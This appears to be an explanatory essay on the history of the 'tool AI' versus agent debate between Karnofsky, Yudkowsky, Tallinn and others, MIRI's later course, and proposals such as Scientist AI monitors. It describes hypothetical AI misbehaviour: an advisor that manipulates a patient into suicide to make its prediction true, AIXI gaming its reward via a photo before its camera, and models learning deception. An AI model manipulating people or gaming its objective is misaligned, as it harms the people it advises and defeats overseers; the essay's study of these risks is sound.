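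Karnofsky did not derive the figure from anything and admitted that he had no tight argument for it. A plan that has to get three independent things right, with a 46% chance of each, succeeds about 10% of the time. So does a plan that has to get ten independent things right, with a 79% chance of each. A high risk of disaster is therefore compatible with fairly good odds at every step. But with a 99% chance at each of ten steps, the plan would succeed about 90% of the time, and Karnofsky gave no reason to prefer the lower numbers.

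In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky asked what Karnofsky could see in advance that all 100 experts would miss. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, since the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and that the traps in specifying those values should therefore be finite too. He added that a careful team would also try to build in ways for the AI to detect errors in its own specification.

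Karnofsky would not need to identify the mistake in advance. If each of 100 experts independently had an even chance of spotting an error, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about one in 10³⁰. The danger comes from errors that the whole field shares. Dai's experience of cryptography is evidence that such errors occur, but it does not establish the 90% figure.

A finite number of traps also doesn't guarantee that people will find them all in time. A commenter pointed out that attackers had recently broken into the web browser Google Chrome, itself a finite program, by chaining together 14 bugs. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly relaxed with two hundred years to work and no penalty for wrong guesses, but that assumes feedback that Karnofsky's scenario lacks.

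Muehlhauser answered in July 2012 that the objection depended on Karnofsky's other main claim, that tool AI would be safer. Without a safer alternative, the objection showed only that Friendliness theory could at best reduce the risk, which the institute had always said. He also added two difficulties. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what exists. There was also no proof yet that an agent could stably optimize the world according to a set of preferences, whereas the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible.

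Muehlhauser was right that research on Friendliness theory would be extremely valuable if it cut the chance of disaster from 99% to 90% in a world where someone was going to build an AGI anyway. But Karnofsky's objection also applies to the decision to switch an AGI on. A team that believed his estimate of the risk should refuse to switch it on while it could still wait, test or stop others, whether or not tool AI is any safer.

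### Less safety, more often

Fox and Sotala preferred a 40% chance of a safety measure that works 40% of the time to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety through a perfect theory. The weaker plan succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the stronger with probability 0.10. They expected projects like OpenCog to finish first in any case. They added that building even a provably Friendly design would involve compromises, and that the design would need imperfect safeguards too.

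Yudkowsky rejected the second 40%. He said he had seen many ideas whose inventors gave them a 40% chance of working when he knew they had no chance. This was partly because he thought small risks would compound over many self-modifications. He also thought that people content with 40% would never examine a design closely enough to find its flaws.

With the other numbers unchanged, the weaker plan is more likely to succeed than the theory if its safeguards work more than 25% of the time. Fox and Sotala argued that when someone at the institute feels 99% sure of something, the actual probability is about 70%. If there is a 70% chance that Yudkowsky is right and the safeguards are worthless, the weaker plan's chance of success falls from 0.16 to 0.048, below the theory's 0.10. Their correction for overconfidence therefore does not justify replacing the theory with the weaker plan.

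They also suggested pursuing both, which is a better argument. If the two efforts are independent, and the safeguards can still be tried whenever the theory fails, the combined chance of success is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.048, or about 14%. With Fox and Sotala's original 0.16, it is about 24%. The drawback is that work on safeguards may take effort away from the theory, and the institute had very few researchers.

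Readers went on to argue about layers of security. One said several fallible barriers are harder to beat than any one of them. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a weakness common to all of them that no human had thought of. Yudkowsky accepted that alarms could reveal an unsafe approach early enough for people to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to fix the problem that set off the alarm and carry on with the same approach.

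In October 2013, Karnofsky was still asking what the institute, by then called MIRI, was doing and why. He brought Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (the transcript is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*). Karnofsky said that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often found themselves calling MIRI's strategy bad. Yudkowsky maintained that safety had to be part of an AI's design from the start.

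### What became of the programme

MIRI later made trust in successors one part of a wider agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses it alongside world-models, decision theory and uncertainty about logical facts, and covers specifying values and designing systems that tolerate errors in separate sections. In December 2020, MIRI reported that a newer, mostly private line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

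Other researchers took up the idea of proof. *Toward Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper that Goertzel criticized, proposes a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI will satisfy the specification if the model is correct. The institute had tried to limit its proof to what happens inside the computer, where conditions are nearly deterministic. The newer proposal extends the proof to the AI's effects on the world, so it depends much more on the model.

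Hibbard had already criticized proofs of this kind in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that an agent has to start from assumed probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about it are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Karnofsky's worry about a flawed world-model applies here too. The approach looks more promising for narrow tasks. An AI that balances an electricity grid needs a specification of voltages and loads, which engineers already know how to write, and it doesn't need a formal account of human values.

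AI has made proofs much easier to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. That proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that people had understood hardly any of the proofs yet. In November, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) relayed an announcement by Levent Alpöge, who said he had got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

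This weakens the old objection that a proof about a complex AI would be too long for anyone to produce or check, but it does less to answer Dai's other worry. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimated that each of OpenAI's results had cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. It found that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians can make that comparison because the problems were already written down, whereas there is no agreed statement of friendliness to compare a formal one with.

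## Would a tool have been safer than a Friendly agent?

Karnofsky thought a formal statement of friendliness might be unnecessary, because people could build an AGI that only gave advice. In 2012 he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which donors had repeatedly asked to evaluate the Singularity Institute. That May he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend it. He objected first that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably end in disaster, and second that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI.

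### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Google Maps scores many possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Karnofsky called this a tool because it gives people information and leaves the decision to them. He saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone.

According to Karnofsky, an agent and a tool both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that would score well.

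Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default, since almost all existing software could run as one. He also thought a tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people design a safe agent later. They could ask the tool what a proposed utility function would lead to before giving that function to anything able to act. His claim about safety doesn't depend on his prediction about the default, because tools could be safer even if most developers preferred to build agents.

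Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute had hardly discussed the idea of building a tool instead of an agent. The closest discussion he could find was a post in which Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought ordinary software was evidence against it.

### The program he sketched for Jaan Tallinn

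Karnofsky had developed the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published their phone call and six weeks of emails, in which Karnofsky outlined a short program:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
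4. Report that action and its predicted effects.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He imagined that scientists would work out how the human brain makes predictions and run the same method on better hardware. The resulting program would not rewrite its own code or act on the world.

Tallinn replied that the prediction step worried him. He called it "a rug" that hid all the potential problems, because that step had to contain all of an AGI's intelligence. He asked how someone who posed a very hard mathematical question could be sure that the search for an answer would have no harmful side effects. Karnofsky answered that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that a computer could do the same by calculating a formula.

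Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent. A simple "master" program could repeatedly query the tool about which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, then send whatever it recommended. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world, which Friendliness theory would not prevent.

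Tallinn finally summarized what he took Karnofsky to believe with at least 99% confidence: that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. If the three claims are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for all three to reach 99%. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's doubts are a good reply to the claim that the institute's work was almost certainly irrelevant, but a weaker reply to the claim that a tool would be safer than an agent, which could be true even if tools were unlikely to come first.

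### Self-improvement, data and races for power

Many of the institute's supporters expected AGI to come from an AI that rewrote its own code, and thought such an AI would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied in the 2012 post that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also expected any AI able to improve itself this way to already be powerful enough to use as it was.

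Another worry was that an AI may need to collect data to make good predictions, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, and if more would help, it displays a proposal for collecting it. People could let the tool take steps without approval once those steps had repeatedly gone well. But each such exemption would make the tool a little more like an agent, and Karnofsky gave no rule for where to stop.

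People might also build agents to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought that anyone reckless enough to do this would ignore Friendliness theory, since applying it would slow them down. He preferred to stop them with security measures. Muehlhauser replied in July 2012 that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky's argument implies that the seventh team would ignore Friendliness theory, but the other teams' tools would not stop it either unless someone used them to do so.

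### Yudkowsky's four missing parts

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that Karnofsky's program did not specify the hard parts. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he listed four things that nobody knew how to build: a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search for plans, and a way to explain a plan to the user.

The search is difficult because no computer can check every possible action. A plan with 50 steps and ten options at each step has 10⁵⁰ versions. Even Google Maps has to use shortcuts, so its answer depends partly on which routes its method finds easily. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check whether a series of moves solves a cube, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An AI that planned better than people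 would have to do original research of this kind and write its own programs, which is much less like looking up a route.

Explaining a plan can be just as hard. An explanation of why Deep Blue moved a pawn would be a tree of billions of possible moves. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. If programmers told the AI to prefer plans that people would understand, it would have to consider how people react to what it tells them.

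Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The example came from a thread called *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, where another commenter objected that a tool would choose its answer separately from how to present it. A simpler case shows why this matters. Suppose an AI must choose between two reports to a patient, and that each report affects his chances:

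| Report | Chance of being true if he never sees it | Chance of being true if he sees it |
|---|---|---|
| "You will die" | 30% | 95% |
| "You will recover" | 70% | 80% |

An AI that chooses the report most likely to be true once the patient has seen it will tell him that he will die, while one that ignores the effect of its report will tell him that he will recover. So the objection is right that a tool can avoid this problem. But ignoring the effect of advice makes predictions worse. A route planner that ignores how drivers respond to its advice might send thousands of them down the same empty street. Another commenter warned that a general predictor might learn about its own influence anyway, since its past behaviour is part of the world it studies.

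Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone, because human advice would not be worth the trouble of getting it. He thought designing a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as designing a safe agent, though a tool that never modified itself would avoid one set of problems. He admitted he had not got far in describing precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. Karnofsky's case depended on that gain, so Yudkowsky had shown that a tool could be dangerous, but not how its danger compared with an agent's.

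### Printing AIXI's plan

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across these programs. No computer can do this exactly, but Karnofsky asked what people should do if they had a good approximation.

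He proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. If the policy looked destructive, people would change what the program was maximizing and try again. If it looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. They could automate more of the process once it had reliably produced good policies.

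Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not represent the goals Karnofsky wanted to give it. AIXI maximizes a quantity calculated from its sense data, such as the signal on its reward channel. Programmers could tell it to make its camera show healthy patients, but putting a photograph in front of the camera would satisfy that goal equally well. Nobody knew how to specify an AI, even one with unlimited computing power, that would pursue something in the outside world while still being able to revise its entire model of that world.

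The printed policy would also be unreadable. AIXI's predictions combine a vast number of programs, which might describe the world in terms of atoms, quantum fields or something no human would recognize, and its plans are just sequences of output signals. Asking about a plan's effects would not be enough either, because every plan has countless effects and a useful answer has to select the ones people care about. Yudkowsky imagined a plan that rescued his grandmother from a burning house but destroyed her music collection. A program that assigned no value to music might leave out that loss.

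Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but said that software developers had repeatedly solved them. His example was Google Maps, which makes good predictions about real roads and displays them on a clear map, even though it has limited data and he wouldn't understand its internal calculations. He asked why AGI would be so different that proving safety in advance would be easier than building a good interface.

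Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a useful comparison. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the entry's developers had good ways of understanding it. He asked for examples of existing software that had needed something closer to proof, and a reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code.

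Yudkowsky gave good reasons why AIXI was a poor basis for a tool, but he acknowledged that other designs need not share its problems. He never explained why a proof would be easier than an interface. His own plans required parts of the AI to be understandable to its programmers, and he guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty. Karnofsky did not explain how people would check a plan that was too complicated for them to follow. This matters because a bad plan for the whole world, unlike a bad driving route, might leave no chance to try again.

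### The scenario and the organization

Karnofsky's third objection was that Friendliness theory would matter only if AI made a sudden jump to general intelligence. He expected specialized AIs to change the world first, or to improve AI research so much that earlier theory became useless. In the 2011 call he compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI might not apply to what happened. Karnofsky put the chance that the distinction would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%. Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds.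 This argument is more secure, but it supports AI safety research in general rather than work on proofs about self-modifying agents in particular.

The rest of the post criticized the institute itself. Karnofsky thought it had few impressive endorsements or achievements, avoided tests of its abilities, and wrongly believed that its staff were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked endorsements and that its leaders had often managed it badly. He defended the time it spent attracting supporters, arguing that it needed money and recruits before it could form a serious research team.

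### Karnofsky changes his mind

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now supported work on the risks of advanced AI. He had once guessed that most AI experts ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments, and that the tool-agent distinction was probably one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people in the field and found that many researchers had simply taken little interest. The good reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also surprised him, and he saw no AI researcher answer it with an argument like his own.

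That silence was evidence about why experts had ignored the institute, but it did not show that tools were unsafe or impractical. Karnofsky gave more direct reasons in a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He now thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that work, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but he saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

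Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky then led, began funding MIRI the same year. MIRI (2016) announced a grant of $500,000, its largest until then, which Open Philanthropy made despite "strong reservations" about the research. A grant of $3.75 million followed in 2017, largely because a leading machine learning researcher had strongly praised MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) still expressed scepticism about the value of MIRI's research, but gave it a reasonable chance of proving extremely valuable. Two more general support grants, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), brought its total general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million by 2020.

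### From chatbots to agents

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push people to replace tools with agents. If human checks take up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double its speed, and if they take a fraction h of the original time, the maximum speed-up is 1/h. People can also start to make the results worse. In a form of chess where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 players were losing games through human slips as trivial as a misplaced click.

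Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. He offered a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can act when acting improves the result and refrain when it doesn't. The proof assumes that the agent learns when to refrain, and it concerns only performance, so a less capable tool might still be safer.

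Some people continued to expect a future without general-purpose agents. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) described a proposal from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which separate AI services would each do one kind of task. On this view, nobody had reason to write a single AI that could both translate languages and play Go. Large language models soon made general-purpose systems normal, although the first popular chatbots mostly answered questions and left any action to people.

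In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing these systems. But it judged that Gwern's prediction was winning, because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could. One commenter noted that chatbots interpreted most requests with considerable common sense, unlike the AIs in MIRI's warnings, which might flood a room when asked to fill a cauldron. This was progress on the first of Yudkowsky's four missing parts. Another commenter warned that a system trained on human writing could also learn deception from it.

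Agents are now common. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from August, describes AI development as increasingly reliant on systems that can act on the world and work with other agents. Karnofsky was therefore wrong to expect AI to remain a tool by default. He was right that planning and acting can be separate steps, but this separation also made them easy to join. Developers often build an agent by connecting a language model to software that, much like Tallinn's master program, carries out the model's proposed actions and returns the results.

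Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has revived the idea of keeping the steps apart. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain its data and estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, without pursuing goals in the world. It could also review an agent's proposed actions and block those that were too likely to cause harm. This use partly avoids the competitive problem because developers could keep their agents, but the checks would still take time and someone would have to insist on them.

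Karnofsky also hoped that a tool would let people see its reasoning clearly. Deep learning has made this much harder, as he recognized in 2016. A tool built from today's models can print a plan and a clear explanation, but people cannot yet reliably check that the explanation matches the calculation that produced the plan.
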